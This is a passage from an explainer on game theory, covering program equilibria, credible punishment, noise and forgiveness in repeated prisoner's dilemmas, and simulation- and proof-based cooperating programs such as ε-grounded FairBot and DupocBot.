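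*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) describes the folk theorem for repeated games as requiring patient players and covering average payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating, for example by taking turns. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players don't need to coordinate, because they can produce any average of the four outcomes' payoffs by randomising independently.

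Tennenholtz proved the theorem with a single program that all the players submit. Its table lists an agreed move for each player and how each of the others should punish that player. With three players, the table has three agreed moves and six punishments. The program compares each player's text with its own, in order. If a text differs, the program plays its part in punishing that player and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its agreed move. The program's move depends on which player it represents, so identical texts can produce different moves.

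The agreed moves don't have to be fair. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. Both could submit this program:

```
if the opponent's text differs from this text:
    return Defect
if this program plays for player 1:
    return Cooperate
otherwise:
    return Cooperate with probability 0.6, else Defect
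```

Player 1 earns 1.8 on average and player 2 earns 3.8. Player 1 would earn 3.4 by defecting if player 2 kept cooperating 60% of the time. But player 2's program defects every time if player 1 submits any other program, so player 1 would then earn at most 1. Player 2 could cooperate as little as one third of the time. Below that, player 1 would earn less than 1 and would do better by submitting DefectBot.

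### Whether the punisher would go through with it

In a repeated game, a player who has threatened to retaliate must still decide whether to do it when the time comes. If retaliating would then be a mistake, the other player has little reason to take the threat seriously. Game theorists test for this with subgame perfection, a condition Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if the strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players would never reach by following them.

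Grim trigger's threat is credible because its punishment, permanent mutual defection, is itself an equilibrium, as Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Once the punishment has started, neither player can gain by being the only one to stop defecting.

Tit for tat does much worse. Suppose two players are using it in the donation game, and one defects once and then returns to the strategy. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on. If the other cooperates instead, both go back to earning 2 a round. With δ at 0.9, retaliating earns about 11 points in total and cooperating earns 20.

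Retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most 1/3, but tit for tat deters the first defection only if δ is at least 1/3. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* calls this an "unrealistic knife-edge condition". (With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit for tat isn't subgame perfect at any δ, because it also fails a check on what happens after both players defect.)

If punishments must be credible, strategies have to make punishing worthwhile for the punisher. This restricts which strategies patient players can use more than it restricts the payoffs they can achieve. In *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) describe a "perfect" folk theorem, which says that requiring credible punishments makes no difference to the available payoffs as δ approaches 1. They also give conditions under which it already makes no difference at some δ below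 1.

A programmer in a program game never has to decide later whether to carry out a threat, so there is no point at which the threat could fail the test. Oesterheld remarked to Filan that the programs in a CliqueBot equilibrium just do what their source code says and aren't rational agents maximising their expected payoff.

Programs can therefore threaten punishments that would hurt the punisher too. Suppose we add a third move to the prisoner's dilemma, "burn", which works like defecting but also takes 10 points from each player. Burning always leaves a player 10 points worse off than defecting, so nobody would believe a threat to do it in an ordinary one-round game. But two programmers could both submit the same program, which burns if the other program's text differs from its own, and otherwise cooperates as player 1 and defects as player 2. Player 1 then earns 0 and player 2 earns 5.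 If player 1's programmer submits anything else, player 2's program burns, and player 1 gets at most −9.

Without the extra move, this outcome can't be an equilibrium, because player 1 could always get 1 by defecting. With the extra move, the threat of burning keeps player 1 cooperating for a payoff of 0, and neither program ever has to burn. Programs that can commit to punishments that also hurt the punisher therefore make more outcomes stable, including worse ones.

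All of this works only if the opponent reads the same code that determines the move. A programmer who could show CliqueBot and run DefectBot would earn 5 against a real CliqueBot. The move that the program selects must also be carried out. Tennenholtz points out that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the moves they select, and he assumes that the moves are carried out. If a programmer can cancel a "burn" after seeing it, the programmer again decides later whether to carry out the threat, and the opponent again has reason to doubt it.

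The same goes for other things that could act as programs, among which Duclaux and colleagues include company bylaws and government constitutions. People can amend both, so a threat written into either is only as reliable as the document is hard to amend.

### Deterring and teaching

Punishment in a repeated game also gives the other player information. Downing's program, for example, learned from tit for tat's replies that it would lose the other player's cooperation if it defected. A partner that defected by mistake, or to see whether it could get away with it, can return to cooperating, which benefits both players for the rest of the game.

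In a single program game, the punished program has no further moves in which to do better. Punishment is therefore useful only if the programmer expected it and wrote a cooperative program as a result.

A program that simulates a repeated game can do something like learning. It might defect early in the simulation, meet retaliation, and be cooperating again by the time it makes its real move. But its programmer had to write that response in advance. If the programmers can submit new programs after each game, they are playing a repeated game themselves, with programs as the moves, and they can apply what they learn from a punishment in one game to the next.

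A mistaken punishment also does more damage when there is no next round. If two tit for tat players somehow both defected in one round of a 200-round game and then went back to cooperating, each would lose 2 points out of 600. Two CliqueBots whose code differs by a space each lose 2 points out of 3 in their only round. So the rate of such mistakes matters a great deal when choosing how a program should respond.

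### How much to punish

An equilibrium calculation gives little reason to punish mildly, since no program carries out the punishment if everyone submits the expected program. Harsh punishment does harm when a program meets an opponent that its programmer didn't plan for. Oesterheld told Filan that if an opponent cooperates 95% of the time, it is unclear how much to punish it for defecting the other 5%. He thought that reasonable, harmless deviations should still lead to a decent outcome, but the papers on program equilibrium mostly don't formalise this.

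An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01 also cooperates about 95% of the time against such an opponent, and both programs average about 2.95 points. A program that cooperated only when its opponent was certain to cooperate would defect every time, averaging 4.8 points while the opponent averaged 0.05.

Deterrence requires much less than that. An opponent that rarely defects gains 2 points each time it does and loses 3 each time the program defects in return, so the program has to defect only two-thirds as often as its opponent. If the opponent defects in 5% of games, the program has to defect in about 3.3%, so defecting in every game is thirty times as much as necessary. The ε-grounded FairBot defects exactly two-thirds as often as its opponent when ε is 1/3, and nearly as often as its opponent when ε is small.

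Games with several ways to cooperate also allow intermediate responses to an opponent that will cooperate only on terms that favour it. Oesterheld suggested staying somewhat cooperative while punishing such demands enough to make them unprofitable. For example, if two programs can divide 10 points and one insists on 6, the other could accept 80% of the time and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. Insisting on 6 then earns 4.8 points on average, slightly less than the 5 from an even split, but the programs still usually reach a deal.

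### Whom to punish

In a two-player game it is clear whom to punish, but with three players a defection may itself be a punishment. This can happen in a game from Cooper and colleagues. Players 2 and 3 each either give 3 points to everyone or keep 8, and player 1 can fine one of them 3 points, which go to the other.

| What the others do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nobody defects* | 6 | 6 | 6 |
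| Nothing | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 fines player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects in return | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 3 defects and player 1 fines player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 defects and player 1 fines player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Either punishment alone leaves player 2 with 8, still more than the 6 it would get by cooperating. Both together bring it down to 5. But if player 1 fines the wrong player, player 2 gets 11, as if nobody had punished it. Players 2 and 3 make the same move in the last two rows, so player 1 can't tell from their moves alone which of them to fine.

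Tennenholtz's program handles this case correctly. When player 3's program defects to punish player 2, its text still matches the agreed text, and only player 2's text differs. Player 1's program therefore fines player 2, but it would also do so if player 2's text differed only by an extra space.

A simulating program has to infer from behaviour who is to blame. Suppose each program can run only one simulation and ε is 0.01. Player 1 simulates player 2 or player 3 at random and fines that player if it defects, while players 2 and 3 simulate and copy each other. If player 2 always defects, player 3 defects in 99% of games. Player 1 then fines player 2 in 49.5% of games and player 3 in about 49%, so the fines nearly cancel out. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting and loses about 3, nearly all because of player 3, for a net gain of about 2.

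Player 1 can't deter both of the other players by changing how often it simulates each one. To deter player 2, its chance of simulating player 2 would have to exceed its chance of simulating player 3 by at least two-thirds, and to deter player 3, the difference would have to be just as large in the other direction. Cooper and colleagues show that punishing whichever player it did *not* see defect doesn't help, because the same conflict arises with the roles reversed.

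Programs that look at a whole imagined history avoid this conflict, because player 1 can punish whoever defected first. As the earlier calculation showed, defecting is then unprofitable when ε is at most 1/6. Player 2 loses at least 0.4 points on average for each defection when ε is 0.1, but could gain up to 0.2 points when ε is 0.2, because the guaranteed punishment is too small.

Filan wondered whether a program that simulates one player punishing another might mistake the punisher for the original offender. Oesterheld replied that the program can tell them apart within its own simulation, because that simulation also includes the earlier defection. If the programs use separate random numbers, player 3's simulation may still show player 2 defecting while player 1's shows everyone cooperating, but in this game the average losses are enough to deter player 2.

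## Noise and forgiveness in repeated play

Axelrod's tournaments had no noise, which is game theorists' term for random errors in making or observing moves. With noise, a player who retaliates will sometimes punish an accident, and the other player may then retaliate in turn. Noise is the main reason for a strategy to be more forgiving than tit for tat.

### The echo of one error

Suppose A and B both use tit for tat, and in round 3 A means to cooperate but defects by accident.

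| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C | D |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and so on. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another error can end the alternation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting. *Include noise*, a page in the Axelrod-Python library's documentation, gives an example of the second case, in which alternation begins in round 4 and becomes mutual defection in round 8.

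If every move is equally likely to go wrong, an error during alternation is as likely to restore mutual cooperation as to cause mutual defection. An error during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run, the players therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 points, no better than if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

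Rarer errors make each phase longer but don't change these proportions. Each phase lasts about 50 rounds if 1% of moves go wrong, and about 500 if 0.1% do. A short game may end before anything goes wrong, but *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that in a long game, tit for tat does much worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Grim trigger is even more fragile, because a single error by either player ends cooperation for good.

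### Forgiving at random

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit for tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, and with probability g after the other player defects. When two players use it, an echo has probability g of ending before each retaliation, so one error leads to (1 − g)/g retaliations on average, which is nine if g is 0.1 and two if g is 1/3. If 1% of moves go wrong, the two players cooperate 92% of the time with g at 0.1 and 97% with g at 1/3, compared with 50% for tit for tat.

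A strategy that forgives too often invites exploitation. If the game is long and errors are rare, the highest safe value of g is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

This bound is usually credited to Molander and to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 article *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. Each term rules out a different way of exploiting the strategy.

The first term covers a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating. The defector gains T − R, then loses R − S if the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. The same calculation limited ε to 1/3 for the ε-grounded FairBot, so g also cannot exceed 1/3.

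The second term covers a player who always defects. That player gets T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise, and the average must not exceed R. This limits the probability of forgiving to at most 1/2, the same limit as for DefectBot against the ε-grounded FairBot.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is therefore 1/3. If mutual defection paid 2.5 instead of 1, the second term would fall to 0.2 and set the limit. In the donation game, both terms equal 1 − c/b, or 2/3 in the usual example. The limit is also lower when the game is likely to end soon, because the game may end before the retaliation. With δ at 0.9 and Axelrod's payoffs, the limit is about 0.26.

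### Repairing the damage

Generous tit for tat forgives deliberate and accidental defections equally often. Contrite tit for tat, which Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, instead keeps track of who is at fault. A player loses its good standing by defecting without cause and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. After defecting by accident, it therefore accepts one retaliation without defecting in return.

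Win-stay, lose-shift, which changes its move only after the other player defects, repairs errors without keeping track of fault.

The table shows what happens when both players use the same strategy and A defects by accident in round 3. The first letter in each pair is A's move.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
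| **Contrite tit for tat** | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

With contrite tit for tat, each player earns 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6. With win-stay, lose-shift, A earns 5 and then 1, so its error loses it no points, while B earns 1 point in total.

A also loses nothing by defecting deliberately. The gain comes a round before the loss, so at Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against win-stay, lose-shift raises A's expected score whenever the game might end in between. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperation and defection, so the defector averages 3 points a round and win-stay, lose-shift only 0.5.

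Even so, the strategy was unexpectedly successful in the evolutionary simulations that Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. Besides correcting mistakes, it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population and making it vulnerable to defectors.

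Both repairs can fail when the other player uses a different strategy. If win-stay, lose-shift plays tit for tat, a single error by either player starts a three-round cycle in which one defects alone, then the other does, then both do, and each averages 2 points a round. Contrite tit for tat can correct its own errors against tit for tat, but if the tit for tat player errs, the contrite player retaliates and the echo begins. Generosity doesn't depend on the other player using the same rule, since an echo with tit for tat stops the first time the generous player forgives.

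### Seeing a defection that didn't happen

In the examples so far, A defected by mistake, and both players knew that A had defected. A player can also misread a move that went as intended. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, call the first kind of error misimplementation and the second misperception.

Contrition corrects only mistakes in making a move, not mistakes in perceiving the other player's move. Suppose two contrite players both cooperate in round 3, but B thinks A defected. B retaliates in round 4. A sees this defection as unprovoked and retaliates in round 5. B believes A already made amends by cooperating in round 4, so B also sees A's defection as unprovoked and retaliates in round 6. They keep alternating as two tit for tat players would, because each believes it is in the right.

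Generous tit for tat still works because it forgives without working out who was at fault. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also recover. In the same example, B defects alone in round 4, both defect in round 5, and both cooperate in round 6.

### Tournaments with noise

*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a noisy tournament of thirteen strategies. The strategies that did well generally cooperated more than their partners, and tit for tat did rather poorly.

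Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three remedies using tournaments, mathematical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies spread. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit for tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without becoming exploitable. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. These results make sense because contrition depends more than generosity does on how the partner responds.

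Later tournaments with larger fields give less support to simple generosity. Knight and colleagues replayed Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat dropped from first place to below Borufsen's more elaborate program, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated on only 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. However, the entrants had written their programs for a tournament without errors, and Knight and colleagues note that many would probably have added a way to handle errors if they had expected them.

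In the field of 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th without noise, fifth with 1% errors and third with 5%. Some of these entries had features that were of little use in Axelrod's friendly field but helped when errors could change moves.

Harper and colleagues also ran their tournament with a 5% error rate. They included several versions of generous tit for tat, but none reached the top fifteen. DBS (Desired Belief Strategy) won with 2.573 points a move, after coming twelfth without noise. It models its opponent's behavior to judge whether an unexpected move was an accident or a real change, an approach that Au and Nau (2006) describe in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*. Two strategies trained on noisy games came next, with 2.534 and 2.515 points. DBS took six times as long to run as the third-placed strategy.

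Axelrod's warning against clever strategies seems even weaker when there is noise. Generous tit for tat doesn't need a model of its opponent, but without one it sometimes forgives players who meant to defect.

### How people respond to errors

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated donation games at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. The players knew this, and they learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had.

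Fudenberg and colleagues distinguished leniency, which is not retaliating after the first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after retaliating. They varied the error rate in games where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
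| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more lenient and forgiving when there were errors than when there were none, but less so at the higher error rate than at the lower one. Fudenberg and colleagues couldn't explain the difference between the two error rates.

They also estimated which strategies people were using. In the game with the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, about 20% used tit for two tats, 7% used tit for tat, and 23% always defected. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium strategy in that game.

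Against the strategies the others were using, tit for two tats would have earned an average of 29.7 points per game, tit for tat 29.0, win-stay, lose-shift 25.4 and always-defect 21.0. A strategy that defected first and then played tit for two tats would have done very slightly better than any of these, but nobody seems to have used it. Tit for two tats did well here partly because the field lacked opponents like TESTER.

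Leniency also did well only when the benefit of cooperation was large enough relative to its cost. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, people cooperated in 32% of rounds, and always defecting earned the most. According to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replication studies, a 2016 replication of the experiment succeeded.

Van Lange and colleagues tested generosity more directly. Participants decided how many coins to give a preprogrammed partner. Some partners gave back the number of coins they had just received, and others gave back one more. Errors that made players give less than they intended reduced cooperation with partners that returned the same number, but the extra coin overcame this effect.

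Just knowing that mistakes happen can make people more forgiving. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) found a similar effect in GPT-4, an older language model, which started cooperating again after a defection when its instructions mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

### Working out what the other player meant

A player who knows the error rate can estimate whether a defection was deliberate. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a learning agent that does this. Before seeing a defection, the agent assigns probability p to its partner intending to cooperate. By Bayes' rule, the defection is more likely to be an accident than deliberate only if p is greater than 1 minus the error rate, so the threshold rises as errors become rarer. If 5% of moves go wrong, the agent must have been more than 95% confident that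 its partner would intend to cooperate.

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with one that took every move at face value, in games of 5,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. Against tit for tat, the agent that inferred intentions scored higher at most error rates, though the advantage disappeared at 25%. When two such agents played each other, they cooperated more than the simpler agents at an error rate of 5%, and about as much at 10%. But at 15%, mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds, and they scored less than the simpler agents.

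Each agent is also learning from the other. If one wrongly concludes that its partner is hostile, it retaliates on purpose, which gives the partner good evidence of hostility. Planning further ahead can make this worse. A partner with a 90% chance of intending to cooperate in each round has less than a 50% chance of doing so seven times in a row, so an agent looking that far ahead will expect a deliberate defection. Tit for tat doesn't form beliefs about its partner, so it can't fail in this way.

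Recent work on evolution also suggests that the damage errors do depends on which strategies are available. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that when players could respond only to their partner's last move and could not randomise, repetition stopped favouring cooperation as soon as there were any errors. The ban on randomising excludes generous tit for tat. When players could also consider their own last move, as win-stay, lose-shift does, repetition still helped cooperation at low error rates.

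Many earlier studies found that evolution produces high levels of cooperation only if cooperating benefits the other player much more than it harms the cooperator. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) attributes this largely to small populations and low mutation rates. In his simulations, every strategy had at least a 0.01% chance of making either move, so occasional mistakes were unavoidable. Populations of 100 often failed to cooperate, but with a mutation rate of 1%, populations of 1,000 reached the highest possible payoff in essentially every prisoner's dilemma he tried. When players could remember two rounds and steady cooperation gave the highest payoff, the strategies that took over were nice and could correct mistakes.

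Cooperation usually broke down in these simulations because the population had gradually become too lenient. When nearly everyone cooperates, little stops strategies that rarely retaliate from spreading, and defectors can then exploit them. Larger populations kept a wider mix of strategies, which slowed this drift.

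## Misprediction and generosity between programs

In repeated play, a player can misperceive a move the other player has already made, whereas a program in a one-shot game can mispredict a move its opponent hasn't made yet. Most papers on program games leave out misprediction by assuming that simulations are exact and proofs can be as long as necessary.

### Four ways to get an opponent wrong

A simulation of an opponent can be inaccurate. The simulated opponent might receive slightly different inputs from the real one, or might run an older version of its code.

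A program that inspects code without running it can mispredict what the code will do. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

Even specialists misread short programs. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect," and gave an example in which it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the program defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough. If it finds a proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true, whatever the opponent does. Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists.

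A time limit can stop a simulation before it finishes. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long, so a program there had to cut off a slow simulation and guess. With ε at 0.01, a chain has a 36% chance of needing more than 100 simulations. If every copy has the same time limit, the real program runs out of time first, because it started first.

A program that searches for proofs can fail to recognize that its opponent will cooperate if the shortest proof is too long. If its proof system is reliable, though, it will never prove that a defector cooperates.

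### How misreadings add up

An ε-grounded FairBot usually gets its prediction through a long chain of simulations, and a mistake anywhere in the chain can reach the real move. Suppose each copy has a probability η of misreading the simulation it runs, taking cooperation for defection or the reverse. The innermost copy cooperates, so the real program cooperates if the number of misreadings in its chain is even. For a chain of n simulations, the probability of this is

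1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)ⁿ.

A chain has exactly n simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaging over all lengths gives the probability that each of two ε-grounded FairBots cooperates:

1/2 + (1/2) · ε/(1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)).

No published paper seems to include this calculation, though it follows directly from how the program works. If ε and η are both 0.01, each program cooperates in about 67% of its games, so a 1% chance of misreading leads it to defect in a third of them. The two real programs run separate chains, so they both cooperate in only 45% of games, and each averages 2.56 points instead of 3.

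Tit for tat does even worse in a long repeated game with 1% errors, cooperating only half the time. The ε-grounded FairBot does better because many of its chains are short. But reducing ε makes the chains longer, and at ε = 0.001 the program cooperates only 52% of the time. A small ε therefore protects against DefectBot but causes more mistakes against other FairBots.

The direction of the errors also affects how often copies cooperate. If copies sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse, no later error can cancel an earlier one. Cooperation then falls to 50% with ε and η at 0.01, and to 9% with ε at 0.001.

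The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A permanent flaw in a simulator reduces cooperation more than independent errors do. If program A's simulator always predicts that B will defect, A cooperates only 1% of the time, and B, which copies A, cooperates about 2% of the time.

Running each simulation twice and comparing the results would catch some errors. But Cooper and colleagues showed that a program that starts two independent simulations at every level will almost never finish when ε is small.

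Misreadings also mean that two ε-grounded FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, because either programmer can do better by submitting CooperateBot instead. CooperateBot runs no simulations, so a FairBot facing it has only one result to misread. With ε and η at 0.01, CooperateBot earns an average of 2.97 points against an ε-grounded FairBot, while a second ε-grounded FairBot earns 2.56.

### Adding generosity

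In repeated play, generous tit for tat limits the damage from errors by sometimes cooperating after a defection. The program version would cooperate with probability g whenever it sees its simulated opponent defect. If y is the probability that each of two such programs cooperates, then a copy sees cooperation with probability

s = (1 − η)y + η(1 − y),

and y has to satisfy

y = ε + (1 − ε)(s + g(1 − s)).

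With g at 1/3 and the other two numbers still at 0.01, y is about 98%. Like the 67%, this figure comes from working through the program's rules, and nobody appears to have tested it in a tournament.

Generosity also makes defection less costly. The program answers a defection with a defection only if it runs a simulation and then doesn't forgive, which happens with probability (1 − ε)(1 − g). It therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot whose grounding probability is

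1 − (1 − ε)(1 − g).

Without errors, the total from grounding (ε) and generosity (g) can't exceed 1/3 if the program is to deter occasional defection. As ε approaches zero, the limit on g approaches 1/3, the same as for generous tit for tat in a long repeated game. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on the total is 2/3.

A program with ε at 0.01 and g at 1/3 slightly exceeds the allowance, with a total of 0.34. An opponent could exploit this by defecting in about 1.5% of games, but would gain less than a thousandth of a point. Lowering g to 0.326 removes that gain and still gives about 98% cooperation when η is 0.01.

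The table shows how often two programs cooperate when 1% of readings are wrong.

| ε | Average simulations per chain | Cooperation without generosity | Highest g within the allowance | Cooperation with that g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 98% | 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 92% | 0.26 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 67% | 0.327 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 52% | 0.333 | 98% |

The last column is the same throughout because all four programs use the whole allowance. The first program runs an average of two simulations to do so, and the last runs 999. A generous program could decide whether to forgive before running its simulation. If it was going to forgive, the result couldn't affect its move, so it could skip the simulation and cooperate. The ε clause already does this, so raising ε has the same effect as this kind of generosity and takes less computation.

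Using the whole allowance also nearly restores the equilibrium. When η is 0.01, a programmer facing such a program would gain less than 0.0001 points by submitting anything other than a copy of it.

Generosity makes FairBot lose more to DefectBot. With 1% misreadings, a FairBot that uses the whole allowance earns 0.66 points against DefectBot, compared with 0.98 for one with ε at 0.01 and no generosity. Against a copy of itself, the generous version earns 2.98 points and the other earns 2.56. If all opponents are either copies or DefectBots, generosity raises FairBot's average score unless more than about 57% of them are DefectBots.

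### Proofs of limited length

Programs that simulate their opponents accumulate errors because each simulation depends on the one nested inside it. A proof-based FairBot instead runs a single search for a proof, but the search needs a limit because no algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that the argument for cooperation still holds when the search is limited.

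Suppose two FairBots each check every possible proof of up to k characters. If a proof that they cooperate fits within that limit, they find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof when there is no limit, but not a short one. The proof also has to describe programs that contain the number k, so raising the limit makes the proof longer.

The proof's length grows much more slowly than the limit, k. A single general proof covers every sufficiently large k, and applying it to a particular k mostly adds the characters needed to write that number. In binary, a billion has 30 digits and a trillion has 40, so raising the limit from a billion to a trillion allows 999 billion more characters but adds only ten digits to the number. The proof therefore fits within the limit for every k above some threshold.

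The general proof uses a limited version of the self-referential sentence from the original argument: "If this sentence has a proof of at most g characters, the programs will cooperate" (g here is a length, not a generosity). Critch chooses a g much larger than the number of digits in k but much smaller than k. The system can then prove the sentence within g characters and still have room to conclude that the programs will cooperate.

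The two programs don't need the same proof-search limit to cooperate. Critch proves a single statement covering every pair of limits above some threshold, then applies it to the two actual limits. The programs can also differ in other ways, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Their search limits must increase with the length of the opponent's code, since proofs about longer programs may be longer. By contrast, programs that simulate each other under time limits will defect, whatever those limits are.

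If the limit on its proof search is too small, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because it can't complete the simple proof that CooperateBot cooperates. Two FairBots also fail to cooperate if just one of them has too small a limit. That program finds no proof and defects, so the other can't prove that its opponent will cooperate and defects too.

A large enough limit on the proof search may be hard to use in practice. Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of length ten. They note that real proof-search software uses shortcuts, and they expect their results to hold for that software too.

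### What the 2026 proofs settled

Critch's theorem relies on assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can check its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assumed that the system could check any proof with a second proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues instead specified a particular system and proved a weaker bound, in which the second proof's length grows no faster than the 16th power of the first's. This is enough because the argument checks only proofs that are very short compared with k. Lean has verified the bound and the result that two DupocBots (FairBots with a limited search) cooperate when k is large enough.

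Duclaux and colleagues show that a sufficient search limit k exists but don't calculate it. In the interview, Filan suggested that the limit only has to be the length of Critch's paper, but a fully formal proof could be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what their programs do because completing the searches would be impractical. A programmer therefore can't tell from the results what limit to choose.

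They also show why some true predictions can't be proved within a given length. Their AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No such proof exists, because finding it would make AntiBot cooperate and so make the proved statement false. The search fails, so "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

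The same problem can arise when a program's move depends on a failed search. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates, so it always cooperates with DupocBot. But to predict this, DupocBot has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If both programs have the same limit and the proof exceeds it, DupocBot still defects.

Whether the proof fits within the length limit depends on how long a proof a system needs to show that it cannot prove a contradiction within a given length, a question Duclaux and colleagues left open. The same question affects PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, because using a stronger proof system doesn't remove the difficulty when proofs have a length limit. Two PrudentBots with equal proof-length limits cooperate if the necessary proofs fit and defect if they don't, and the same is true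 of PrudentBot against DupocBot.

A program with a much larger limit on proof length than its opponent can prove that the opponent's proof search fails, because there are only finitely many proofs within the opponent's limit to check. This doesn't help two PrudentBots that each use a single limit for all their proof searches, because each would need a much larger limit than the other.

All of the simulated populations reached full cooperation when Duclaux and colleagues assumed that these proofs don't fit, and 95.9% did when they assumed that the proofs do fit. These errors can therefore change individual matches without much affecting how often cooperation spreads.

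### After a failed search

When its search for a proof fails, DupocBot defects, whereas CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues point out that if proofs are limited to ten characters, CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

A generous DupocBot could cooperate with probability g after a failed search. DefectBot would then average 1 + 4g points against it, so g has to be less than 1/2 to keep that average below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The same limit applies to generous tit for tat against a constant defector.

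This limit is higher than the 1/3 for a simulating program because the generous DupocBot responds to occasional defection as it does to constant defection. If an opponent defects in 1% of games, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so DupocBot cooperates with probability g, just as it would if the opponent always defected. An opponent that defects at all therefore does best to defect every time, and keeping g below 1/2 makes that unprofitable.

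Two such programs still cooperate with certainty, even with generosity, when their search limits are large enough, because Löb's argument doesn't depend on what they do after a failed search. If both limits are too small and g is 0.4, each program cooperates 40% of the time and averages 2.04 points, compared with 1 point if both always defected after a failed search.

But neither programmer has a reason to keep this generosity. If one sets g to zero, the other program still can't find a proof and cooperates 40% of the time, so the programmer who made the change now averages 2.6 points. In a repeated game, forgiving the other player can restore cooperation in later rounds, but here it only gives the opponent points.

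Generosity after a failed proof search does raise a program's score against an opponent that simulates it, because the opponent's move then depends on the program's own generosity. An ε-grounded FairBot copies the proof-based program's moves, including its generous ones. With ε at 0.01, a DupocBot that always defects after a failed search earns 1.04 points against this FairBot, while one that cooperates with probability g = 0.4 earns 2.06.

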